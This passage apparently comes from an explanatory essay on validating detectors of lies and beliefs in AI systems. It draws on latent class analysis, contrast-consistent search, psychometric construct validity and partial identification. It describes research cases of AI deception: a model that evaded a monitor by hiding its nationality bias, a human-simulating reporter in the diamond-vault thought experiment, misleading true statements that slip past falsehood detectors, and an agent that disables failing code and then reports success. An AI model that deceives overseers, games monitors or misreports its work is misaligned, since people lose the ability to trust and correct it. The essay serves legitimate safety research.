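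An invented example shows how a model can fit perfectly and still be misleading. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have an infection, 200 have recovered from it and 700 have never had it. Several antibody tests, which err independently within each group, are each positive for 90% of the infected, 90% of the recovered and 5% of the rest. A two-class model will estimate the prevalence at 30%, and each test's sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95%. These figures are correct if the condition is ever having had the infection. If the condition is current infection, each test's specificity is only 76%, because it is also positive for 180 of the 200 people who have recovered.

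To distinguish infected people from recovered ones, the investigators would need a different kind of test, such as culture, that is positive only during an infection. More antibody tests of the same kind would not help, because two classes would still explain all the results. A model with three classes would not help either, because the antibody tests cannot tell infected and recovered people apart.

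If each test is instead positive for half of the recovered people, the class may not correspond to any medical category. Applying the three-test formulas to three such tests gives a prevalence of 22%, between the 10% who are infected and the 30% who have ever been infected. The estimated sensitivity is 76%, below the true 90%, so in this case the estimate overstates the share of cases missed. Uebersax's result does not apply because infected and recovered people in the same class have different chances of testing positive.

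In medicine, a definition of the disease can help investigators recognize such problems. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* recommends that they justify their assumptions using a clear clinical definition and biological knowledge of how the test results arise. An AI system's beliefs have no comparable definition. Neither do many psychological attributes, which is why psychologists developed the methods of construct validation.

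### Contrast-consistent search

Some truth detectors for AI systems also look for an unobserved class without using any labels. Burns and colleagues introduced one in 2022, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, finds a probe by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has three steps:

1. Write each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". For example, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? No".
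2. Record the model's activations at the end of each version. Subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" one, and do the same for "no". Otherwise, the clearest difference between the two versions would be the last word.
3. Train a probe that converts the activations into a probability of being true. Call it p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. The training minimizes the average of this quantity, called the loss:

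loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second term prevents the probe from meeting that requirement by giving every answer a probability of 0.5. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has a loss of 1.45.

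On ten varied datasets, probes trained this way were more accurate than the answers the model gave when asked directly. But other properties besides truth also satisfy the formula. Suppose each question also mentions which answer Alice prefers. A probe that gave a probability of 1 to that answer and 0 to the other would have zero loss, the same as a probe that always recognized the truth. Any yes-or-no feature of the questions would do equally well, as long as the activations represent it clearly enough for a probe to find.

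*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) showed that the method sometimes detected whether an answer agreed with a character in the prompt, or whether the prompt contained irrelevant extra words, rather than whether the answer was true. The method also has the mirror-image problem of latent class models, since swapping "true" and "false" throughout barely changes the loss.

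### Tests on harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026). Some used no labels, including contrast-consistent search and a method that asks the model to label examples and then repeatedly feeds its labels back to it. Others learned from easy questions with known answers, in the hope that this would carry over to harder ones. The language models were two versions of Llama 3.1, from 2024.

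**Other prominent features.** In one test, a language model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. When the prompt said that a professor favoured one answer, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense did so by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is the most prominent of the three features in the model's activations.

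In another test, the methods classified statements by politicians and other public figures. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly sorted the statements by political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, all but one of the methods followed the comment's toxicity at least about as closely as its explicitness. A team that evaluated such a detector only on questions about toxicity would conclude that it worked.

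**Unbalanced data.** Contrast-consistent search works best when about half of the answers in the training data are correct, but a team without labels cannot check the proportion. Its probes did much worse when trained only on correct mathematics solutions than when trained on balanced data. The researchers were surprised that probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well as with balanced data, or better.

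Canavan and colleagues also tested whether the methods could recognize sequences of computer commands that download and run malicious software. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on easy questions, which does not use the unbalanced data, had an AUC above 0.75. Its AUC was 0.87 with the larger Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

Even these scores may partly reflect something other than malice. A weaker AI model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A detector could therefore do fairly well by recognizing the weaker model's style.

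**Questions without a correct answer.** The researchers also mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. An ideal method would give correct solutions a high score, incorrect ones a low score and opinions a score in between. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. In some cases, contrast-consistent search separated the mathematics from the politics rather than true statements from false ones. This resembles the leptospirosis problem, since the methods assume two states but the data contain a third.

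In these tests, the researchers gave the label-free probes an advantage by using labels to decide which end of each probe's scale meant true, which a team without labels could not do. However, some of the datasets are artificial, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics, and the tests did not cover methods that retrain the whole language model.

### What is true and what a human would believe

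The most difficult alternative to truth is what a human would believe. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while a person watches through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The person would still see a diamond, but the AI's internal state might contain the information that the real one is gone.

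Developers want to train a second program, the reporter, that answers questions using the AI's internal state. They train it on situations where they know whether the diamond is there. One possible reporter gives the answer that the AI's internal state supports. Another, the human simulator, works out what the person would believe after watching the camera. Both give the same answers in every situation the person understands correctly. If the training data contain situations that fooled the people who labeled them, the human simulator will fit the labels better than the first reporter.

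The same problem arises without labels. A person who believes that the diamond is in the vault also believes that "the diamond is gone" is false, so human belief satisfies the formula for contrast-consistent search just as truth does. Detectors that all follow human belief will agree with one another even when the human is wrong. In a latent class model, that agreement will count as evidence of accuracy, as it did with the graduates who consistently denied their low grades.

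Suppose a detector flags 95% of the statements that a careful person would reject and 5% of those the person would accept. On questions that people can answer correctly, its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. But a successful lie is one that the person accepts, so the detector flags only 5% of successful lies. This matches the formula for missed cases, where k is 1 for these lies and the share missed is 5% + 90%, or 95%. The detector therefore fails on the lies for which people most need it, and its results on ordinary questions would not reveal this.

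This is a worst case, and it isn't clear how often real detectors learn to simulate human beliefs. The test with the professor gives some reason for concern because it shows that a probe can pick up another person's opinion instead of the truth, even when the problem is simple. But the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points and did not collapse, so the probes were probably picking up a mixture of the opinion and the truth.

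### Finding the right class among several

One response is to look for several candidate classes instead of one, in the hope that truth is among them. Canavan and colleagues did this by combining 128 or 256 probes. Some pointed in random directions, and others followed the main ways in which the activations for "yes" and "no" differed. Without using labels, one version counted each new probe positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the examples, and negatively otherwise. Such a procedure will tend to strengthen whatever feature most of the probes share, which may not be truth.

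Combining probes helped on some tests, but not consistently. On the political statements, the only methods that followed factual accuracy more closely than political leaning were combinations of probes based on the main differences in the activations. But when a professor's opinion was present, rescaling the probes so that no single one dominated made the combinations less accurate.

Investigators who have a list of candidates need to learn less from labeled cases. To choose between two candidates, they need only cases on which the candidates disagree. If the candidates are political leaning and accuracy, such cases are easy to find, and even one true and one false statement from each side would be informative. If the candidates are human belief and truth, they disagree only when people are mistaken, and investigators can use those cases only if they can discover the mistake.

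A related response is to add easy cases with known answers. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe entirely on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It was the best method for detecting malicious commands with unbalanced data, but it still failed to separate accuracy from political leaning. They also trained a probe on both the easy statements and the unlabeled hard ones, and used the easy statements to set the weight of each probe in a combination. These mixtures sometimes did better than either approach alone but did not reliably solve any of the three problems.

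Easy cases can rule out features that are unrelated to truth on those cases, such as the opinion of a professor who is often wrong, but not human belief, because people get the easy cases right. To separate human belief from truth, developers could stage situations that fool people, such as a theft of the diamond, while knowing the truth themselves. This would work only if the detector treated staged deceptions the same way as real ones that nobody has discovered.

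Researchers can also try to remove the unwanted feature. In 2024, Laurito and colleagues proposed sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from the activations in it, so that a feature that distinguishes the clusters has less influence on the probe. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the mathematics problems that included a professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

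They did not test stricter consistency requirements, such as requiring that a probe never rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Such requirements would exclude features that do not behave like beliefs, such as punctuation, but not the beliefs of a person who reasons consistently from a misleading camera image.

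## How do psychologists validate a measure of something nobody can observe?

Psychologists want to measure attributes such as anxiety and hostility, which nobody can observe directly. Other tests and expert opinions are too unreliable to serve as a gold standard. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to decide what evidence a test of such attributes needs. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote the best-known answer, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which describes how to validate a test when no available standard is fully adequate.

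They give the example of "compulsive rigidity". Suppose some patients count the dots when they copy a dotted figure, and psychologists want to know whether this is a sign of rigidity. They could compare it with a psychiatrist's rating, but the psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so there is no reason to treat the psychiatrist's rating as the correct answer.

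A construct is an attribute, such as rigidity or anxiety, that researchers propose in order to explain behavior. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of that attribute.

### A network of predictions

Cronbach and Meehl's method is to work out what else should be true if a test measures the attribute, and then check. In their invented example, a test is meant to measure how prone people are to anxiety. Students with higher scores have sweatier palms after hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. This fits the interpretation, but the test might instead measure academic ambition. Further studies help to distinguish the two:

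| Compared with the test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sweating after news of a failed exam | 0.50 |
| Tenseness, as rated by fraternity brothers | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| An established anxiety questionnaire | 0.68 |
| Social class, career aims and values | Close to zero |

If the test measured academic ambition, scores should be related to career aims, and ambition would not explain why high scorers think less clearly when they receive shocks. Anxiety explains the whole pattern better, although no single row establishes this and none of the comparisons is a gold standard.

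Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws behind such predictions a nomological network. The laws can connect the attribute to other attributes or to behavior, but at least some must involve things people can observe, or nobody could check the network. Researchers must also state the network clearly enough for others to reject it. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as attacking people and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince only one of them.

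A correlation can be too high as well as too low. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitudes toward the church, but some people attend without enthusiasm and some admirers stay at home. If the test separated the two groups perfectly, it would probably be measuring attendance rather than attitudes.

This process can start from a poor standard and end with a better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury column interested them because it roughly agreed with those judgments. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch. For example, they gave nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material. Physicists eventually explained why mercury expands when heated, and people now trust a thermometer over touch when the two disagree.

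The evidence can set limits on a test's validity, though it rarely yields a single figure. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives 16%, so at least that share of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a puzzle that requires creativity, the same calculation gives a tentative lower limit of 36% for the relevant share. That share would then be between 36% and 84%.

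### When a prediction fails

If a prediction turns out to be wrong, there are three possible explanations:

- the test does not measure the attribute;
- the theory about the attribute is wrong;
- the study was a poor test of the prediction.

Psychoanalysts of the 1950s, for example, linked paranoia to repressed homosexuality, and some claimed to find signs of homosexuality in how people described inkblots. If paranoid patients did not show more of these signs, the inkblot test, the theory of paranoia, or both could be wrong.

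Cronbach and Meehl advise looking at the previous evidence for the test and for the theory. Alfred Binet's intelligence test first gained acceptance because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions. By 1955 it had so much other support that if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for reasons the teachers were mistaken. When neither the test nor the theory has a strong record, choosing between them is a gamble. Researchers who change the theory to fit the result then have to test the new version on new data. Meanwhile, people who want to use the test for decisions should treat it as unproven.

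In the previous section, adding a professor's opinion to the prompt made most probes less accurate. The probes may have been detecting the opinion instead of the model's belief. However, a professor's opinion is usually evidence, so the model may have believed the professor, in which case the probes measured its belief correctly.

### Two traits and two methods

Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same attribute, or because some people choose extreme answers on any questionnaire. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell the difference. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations. In this invented example, people answer questionnaires about their own anxiety and anger, and a friend rates them on both:

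| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Anger, questionnaire | Anxiety, friend | Anger, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | |
| Anger, questionnaire | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| Anxiety, friend | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Anger, friend | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.40 | (0.82) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how closely a measure's results agree when researchers repeat it. The bold numbers are correlations between different methods of measuring the same trait. They are well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity.

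Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits are distinct enough from each other. The bold numbers should be higher than the two values of 0.15, which compare different traits measured by different methods, and higher than 0.45 and 0.40, which compare different traits measured by the same method. Both conditions hold here.

The anxiety questionnaire correlates at 0.45 with the anger questionnaire but only 0.15 with the friend's rating of anger. Most of this gap probably comes from shared method variance, which is variation that two sets of scores have in common because researchers measured both traits the same way. For example, someone who chooses high numbers throughout will appear both anxious and angry on the questionnaires.

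Real results were often much worse. Campbell and Fiske reexamined a 1934 study of schoolchildren that measured courtesy and honesty through classmates' ratings and a word-association test:

| | Invented example | Courtesy and honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.13, 0.12 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.74, 0.27 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.14, 0.06 |

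Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with the word-association test for honesty. The classmates may have been rating how much they liked each child. The word-association test also had a low reliability of 0.38. Random error alone would have limited the correlation between the two honesty measures to about 0.55, which is still far above the observed 0.12.

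A test can also fail because it measures a trait already known by another name. In a 1936 study, three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the corresponding part of a general test of mental alertness, so there was little sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

The comparison works best if the methods are independent, which latent class models also require. If the methods overlap, all the correlations between them rise, and researchers can judge validity only by how far the bold numbers exceed the others. Statisticians have since developed models that estimate the effects of traits and methods separately. But according to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, these models often fail to converge, and researchers don't agree on how to specify them.

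### What makes a test valid?

A pattern of correlations does not show that an attribute causes a test's scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure reading ability. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) therefore proposed a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because mercury expands as its temperature rises.

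The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead treat validity as how well the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of the scores. An arithmetic test might be a good basis for placing children in classes but a bad one for hiring accountants. Kane asks researchers to set out each step of the argument from a score to a decision, and then check the doubtful steps. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, describes the difference as whether validity is a property of the instrument or of the inferences people make from it. The main American standards for educational and psychological testing follow Messick and Kane.

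The choice matters for truth detectors. Suppose a judge compares an AI system's statements with an encyclopedia and flags the false ones. On Kane's approach, there could be a good argument for using the judge to catch factual errors. On Borsboom's definition, the judge is not a valid measure of what the system believes, because the belief has no effect on the score. Now suppose the system's belief affects a probe's score slightly, but other features affect it much more. The probe meets Borsboom's condition, but a company would be unwise to withdraw a product because of the probe's score.

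A lie detector seems to need to meet both requirements. People most need a detector when they can't look up the answer, so its score has to depend on the belief itself. They also need to know how often the detector is wrong where they plan to use it.

Psychologists agree less about the network of predictions. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends abandoning it and judging theories by how well they explain the evidence. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the method is sound but that few psychologists have used it, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

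### Categories and continua

Sensitivity and specificity are defined for conditions that people either have or do not have. Cronbach and Meehl noted that some attributes, such as amnesia, are present or absent, while others, such as cheerfulness, are a matter of degree. Fitting a two-class model cannot show which kind an attribute is, because the model divides people into two classes either way.

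Meehl later developed methods for investigating the question. One of them uses three measures. Researchers sort people by their scores on one measure, divide them into groups from low to high, and calculate the covariance of the other two measures within each group. If there are really two categories, and the measures are unrelated within each category, this covariance is:

covariance = p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

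Here p is the share of the group that belongs to the higher category, and D₁ and D₂ are the differences between the two categories' average scores on the two measures. Among low scorers p might be 5%, so p(1 − p) is about 0.05. Among middle scorers p is about 50%, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25. Among high scorers p(1 − p) falls again. The covariance therefore peaks in the middle. If the attribute is a continuum, the covariance usually stays fairly level, although skewed scores can make the pattern hard to read.

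Lying could be a matter of degree because beliefs can be. An AI system might say that a bridge is safe when its internal state puts the probability of that at 1%, 40% or 60%. If lies form a continuum, a detector's sensitivity depends on where researchers set the cutoff for a lie. Some statements may not fit the scale at all. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore introduces a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes.

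### Why deception is hard to label

Validating a deception detector requires a theory of what counts as deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. They argue that nobody yet has the examples needed to evaluate such a detector, because it is hard to confidently label an AI system's behavior as deceptive or honest.

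Deception can be automatic or strategic. A stick insect fools birds without doing anything, while a poker player who bluffs takes the opponent's beliefs into account. Other cases are less clear. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then run off to play. It may understand what its owner will think, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether the dog changes tactics when the owner is clearly skeptical.

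AI behavior can be equally ambiguous. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalize. This could be a plan to hide the reason for its decisions, or a habit of writing more critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the task was so narrow.

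A common way to make models lie is to put them in a fictional situation. In an example from MASK, a set of tests for honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who has to tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its character's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this as dishonest, but Gemini may have been writing fiction, with no more intent to deceive than an actor playing a liar. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or machine learning engineers, which it seldom did for prompts from real products.

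In another test, Gemma 3 27B was given a question about viruses and told that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. The user asked for only a single letter. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. It seems to have been refusing within the requested format, since explaining the wrong answer would have defeated any attempt to fool the user.

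**Lies or changed beliefs.** Researchers often establish what a model believes with one prompt and assume that it still believes this under another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. A researcher might call its later claim to be Qwen a lie. But Gemini usually kept to the claim under questioning, and gave it up only in response to convincing evidence or unusually forceful prompts. A prompt telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. The difference between the two prompts' effects supports this conclusion, but persistence alone would not, because a model determined to lie would also keep to its claim.

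### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues considered five ways around these problems:

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect any statement that the model knows to be false, whatever its intention | Researchers still need to know what the model believes, and whether fiction counts as false |
| Label deception using the reasoning that the model writes down | The detector may find only deception that the model puts into words |
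| Train a model to hold a chosen belief and lie about it | Training may produce only a reflex, and the better a model hides a belief, the harder it is to confirm |
| Study apparent deception in realistic tasks | There are many other possible explanations for the behavior |
| Train on simple deception and hope that the detector also works on strategic deception | Nobody can check whether it does without examples of strategic deception |

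They consider these approaches valuable but insufficient alone. They object to the last one because, even if such a detector worked, its developers would need evidence of this before anyone took a major step, such as withdrawing a model, based on its output.

A detector of known falsehoods can also miss deception that involves no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceived by making misleading statements that were not false. This counts against Smith and colleagues' suggestion that detecting known falsehoods could catch every case of strategic deception, which they base on the view that deceiving requires the ability to state a known falsehood. For example, if an AI system deleted a file yesterday and says that it has deleted nothing today, even a perfect detector of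 false statements should not flag the statement. Follow-up questions might force the system to lie, but someone would have to think to ask them.

Training a model to hold a belief works better if the belief affects more than what the model says about it, as in the translation tasks that Cooney and colleagues gave their models.

### Do language models have beliefs?

On Borsboom's definition, a belief detector can be valid only if language models have beliefs. Smith and colleagues use a practical test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief helps predict what it does. If a dog wants food and believes there is some on the table, we expect it to go to the table. Knowing any two of the dog's belief, desire and action helps us work out the third.

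This is harder with a language model. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, but it is unclear what, if anything, a model wants. In an ordinary conversation, a model only makes statements, so we can't check what it says against what it does, as we can with a person. Its beliefs may also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues therefore see more promise in studying AI agents, which act as well as talk. If an agent reports that its program works but has disabled the part that fails, disabling that part is evidence against the report.

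*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) argues, against some critics, that training a language model to predict the next word does not rule out its having beliefs. A system may need to track what is true in order to do something else well. For example, a model will better predict the text of a travel guide if its internal state records which cities are on the coast. Levinstein and Herrmann say that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

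They also tested whether existing probes could measure beliefs, if models had them. They trained probes on true and false statements, using the activations of Meta's LLaMA 30B, and then tried negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Anything that believes a statement should reject its negation. The table shows the probes' accuracy across three layers of the model:

| | Scientific facts | Facts about companies |
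|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after broader training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

On the negated scientific facts, the probes did worse than a coin toss, as they would if the word "not" had little effect on their output. The broader training did not help much, even though it included the original version of every negated statement and negations from the other topic.

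Either the probes did not measure belief, or the model did not have consistent beliefs about these statements. Levinstein and Herrmann favour the first explanation, and think the probes learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training data. They expect that training on more negations would produce better probes, but doubt that this would solve the general problem.

### Predictions for a belief detector

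Suppose that a detector outputs a score for how strongly an AI system believes a statement. A simple theory of belief makes these predictions:

| What researchers do | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Reword the statement or translate it | Stay about the same |
| Negate the statement | Reverse |
| Show the system strong evidence against the statement | Fall |
| Give the system a task where success depends on whether the statement is true | Match what the system does |
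| Tell the system to lie about the statement | Stay about the same |
| Change the punctuation, the required format or the politics of the speaker | Stay about the same |
| Test a popular misconception that the system avoids in its own work | Be low |
| Test a falsehood that the system relies on in its own work | Be high |

A belief detector's scores should also not predict whether an answer follows instructions, or whether a statement is left-wing, except where these correlate with what the system believes. And the scores should disagree with the facts wherever the system is mistaken. If they matched the facts even there, the detector would be measuring something other than belief, just as a test that perfectly identified churchgoers would not be measuring attitudes.

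Some of these predictions are more informative than others. A detector that tracks what most people believe would pass the rewording and negation tests but fail the popular misconception test. A detector that tracks obedience would fail when researchers changed the required format.

Every prediction also depends on assumptions about the system. Matching a score to an action works only if the system was trying to succeed at the task. The prediction about instructions to lie depends on the instructions not changing the system's belief, and the experiment with Qwen's name gives some reason to doubt that. One failed prediction would therefore not show that a detector is invalid, but failures on several unrelated predictions would be hard to attribute to wrong assumptions.

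### Checks on AI benchmarks and self-reports

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to other measurements of AI. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, often meant to measure a broad ability such as reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% had evidence of construct validity. About 78% had a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

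Agreement between benchmarks can also be misleading, because larger language models tend to do better on nearly all of them. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the abilities standard statistical models extract from benchmark scores often reflect little besides model size. A statistical model that accounted for size separately fitted the data better and predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately.

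The clearest use of several methods at once concerns what models say about themselves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models to rate their own behavior on 300 items, 30 times each. The answers revealed five consistent traits, with reliabilities of at least 0.93. Contreras then compared them with ratings of the models' actual responses by people and by AI judges:

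| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and people's ratings was only 0.09. People and AI judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, but the models' self-descriptions matched neither group's ratings. Contreras also compared two kinds of self-report about the same tendency, a direct question and a choice between responses to a scenario, and found that the two rankings of the models were unrelated.

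For responsiveness, the models' self-reports matched the AI judges' ratings much better than they matched people's ratings. With only 25 models, this could be chance, but it suggests a risk for lie detection. If a team checks an AI judge by asking models whether they lied, the judge and the models may agree because they had similar training.

Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, borrowed another tool from psychology, the scales clinicians use to detect when a patient's answers are uninformative. Twenty models answered 524 questions and, after most answers, chose whether to keep the answer and whether to bet on it. Cacioli classified four models as giving uninformative or misleading signals of confidence. One, DeepSeek-R1, tended to withdraw its correct answers and keep its wrong ones.

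Cacioli reports a correlation of 0.82 between how often models kept wrong answers and how often they bet on them, and presents this as evidence of convergent validity. But the same model made both choices, about the same answers and in the same format, so the correlation is closer to reliability by Campbell and Fiske's standard. The screening also passed an artificial respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random, so passing it does not show that a model's confidence is informative.

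A low correlation does not always mean that a measure is bad. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had a language model read submissions to the European Commission from 348 organizations and individuals and rate how much concern about AI each expressed. Repeated ratings correlated above 0.99 with each other, but only 0.03 to 0.18 with the same respondents' survey answers. The language model may have misread the submissions, but respondents may also have expressed different levels of concern in public arguments and in a survey. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina lean toward the second explanation, partly because the gap differed between types of respondent. Business associations, for example, expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey.

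### Has anyone validated a truth detector this way?

Researchers have carried out parts of this program on truth detectors. Levinstein and Herrmann's negations test whether scores are consistent. The questions with square brackets test whether a probe can distinguish honesty from obedience, and the politicians' statements test whether it can distinguish accuracy from political leaning. The title of *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* is the same kind of question about probes in general. Cooney and colleagues looked for effects of hidden beliefs on unfamiliar tasks, but they were checking their labels, not the detectors.

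Natarajan and colleagues' probes for different types of deception cover another part. Six of them had highly correlated scores, but all six probed the same layer of one model. Evasion, forgery and white lies may really have much in common inside the model, or the probes may share method variance, as the classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty probably did. We can't tell which explanation is right from correlations within a single method.

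No published study appears to have built a full multitrait-multimethod matrix for truth detectors. A small one would need only four detectors: a probe and a judge for lies, and a probe and a judge for something people might confuse with lies, such as fiction. Researchers would apply all four to the same statements. If the two lie detectors correlated at 0.6 and the two probes at 0.2, that would be good evidence that the lie detectors respond to something specific to lies. If these correlations were reversed, the probe for lies would mostly be measuring whatever probes have in common.

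## What can be concluded without assuming independence?

Construct validation can show that a detector responds to lies, but it does not produce an error rate. Latent class models produce one if investigators know how the detectors' errors are related. Without that knowledge, investigators can still draw some conclusions, but most require information from outside the detectors' reports.

### Any share of lies fits any set of reports

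In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study panels of language models that label items, for example as toxic or harmless. They prove that if the models can share errors in any way, the labels alone provide no information about prevalence.

The proof takes one line. Let r be any pattern of reports, such as two detectors flagging a statement and a third not flagging it, and let p be the share of statements that are lies. Then:

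P(r) = p × P(r | lie) + (1 − p) × P(r | honest)

Assuming independence restricts the two probabilities on the right. Without that assumption they can take any values, so an investigator can set both equal to P(r), the observed frequency of the pattern:

p × P(r) + (1 − p) × P(r) = P(r)

This holds for every p from 0 to 1. It describes detectors whose reports have nothing to do with lying. Suppose ten detectors all flag the same 30% of statements and no others. Their agreement doesn't show that 30% of the statements are lies, because all ten might be detecting fiction, in which case the share of lies could be anything.

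Collecting more data does not help. Chen and colleagues also consider methods whose 95% intervals are reliable however the errors depend on each other. They prove that any such method must give an interval of 0 to 100% at least 90% of the time.

Assuming that lies attract at least as many flags as honest statements does not rule out the solution in the proof, where both attract equally many. Requiring strictly more flags for lies changes little, since the difference could be tiny.

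Investigators can't rule out any value for the share of lies unless they specify how much the answers differ between lies and honest statements. Suppose a model answers five questions about each statement, and on average two of the answers indicate a lie. If investigators know that the average is at least 2.5 for lies and at most 1.5 for honest statements, the share of lies must be between 14% and 80%, which is still a wide range but narrower than 0% to 100%.

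### Ranges from a minimum accuracy

Knowing a detector's minimum accuracy usually narrows the range much more. Suppose that its sensitivity is at least a, its specificity is at least b, and it flags a share w of all statements. It must flag at least a × p of the statements, because it catches at least that many lies. Therefore:

p ≤ w / a

It can flag at most all of the lies and a share 1 − b of the honest statements, so w is at most p + (1 − p)(1 − b). Rearranging gives:

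p ≥ (w + b − 1) / b

If the sensitivity is at least a = 80%, the specificity is at least b = 90%, and the detector flags 30% of statements, then between 22% and 37.5% of the statements are lies. At the lower end, the detector catches every lie and wrongly flags a tenth of the honest statements. At the upper end, it misses a fifth of the lies and flags no honest statements. If the sensitivity and specificity were exactly 80% and 90%, 28.6% of the statements would be lies.

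Investigators can calculate a range from each of several detectors and keep only the values that fall within every range. They do not need to know whether the detectors share errors, because each range depends on only one detector's accuracy.

Evaluators can also use what they know about a particular pattern of reports. If at least 90% of the statements that every detector flags are lies, and the detectors all flag the same 10% of statements, then at least 9% of all statements are lies. The 90% figure has to come from outside knowledge, because detectors can all agree and still be wrong.

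Chen and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 chatbot responses that three language models from 2023 had labeled as toxic or not. Experts had also judged the responses and found 65% of them toxic.

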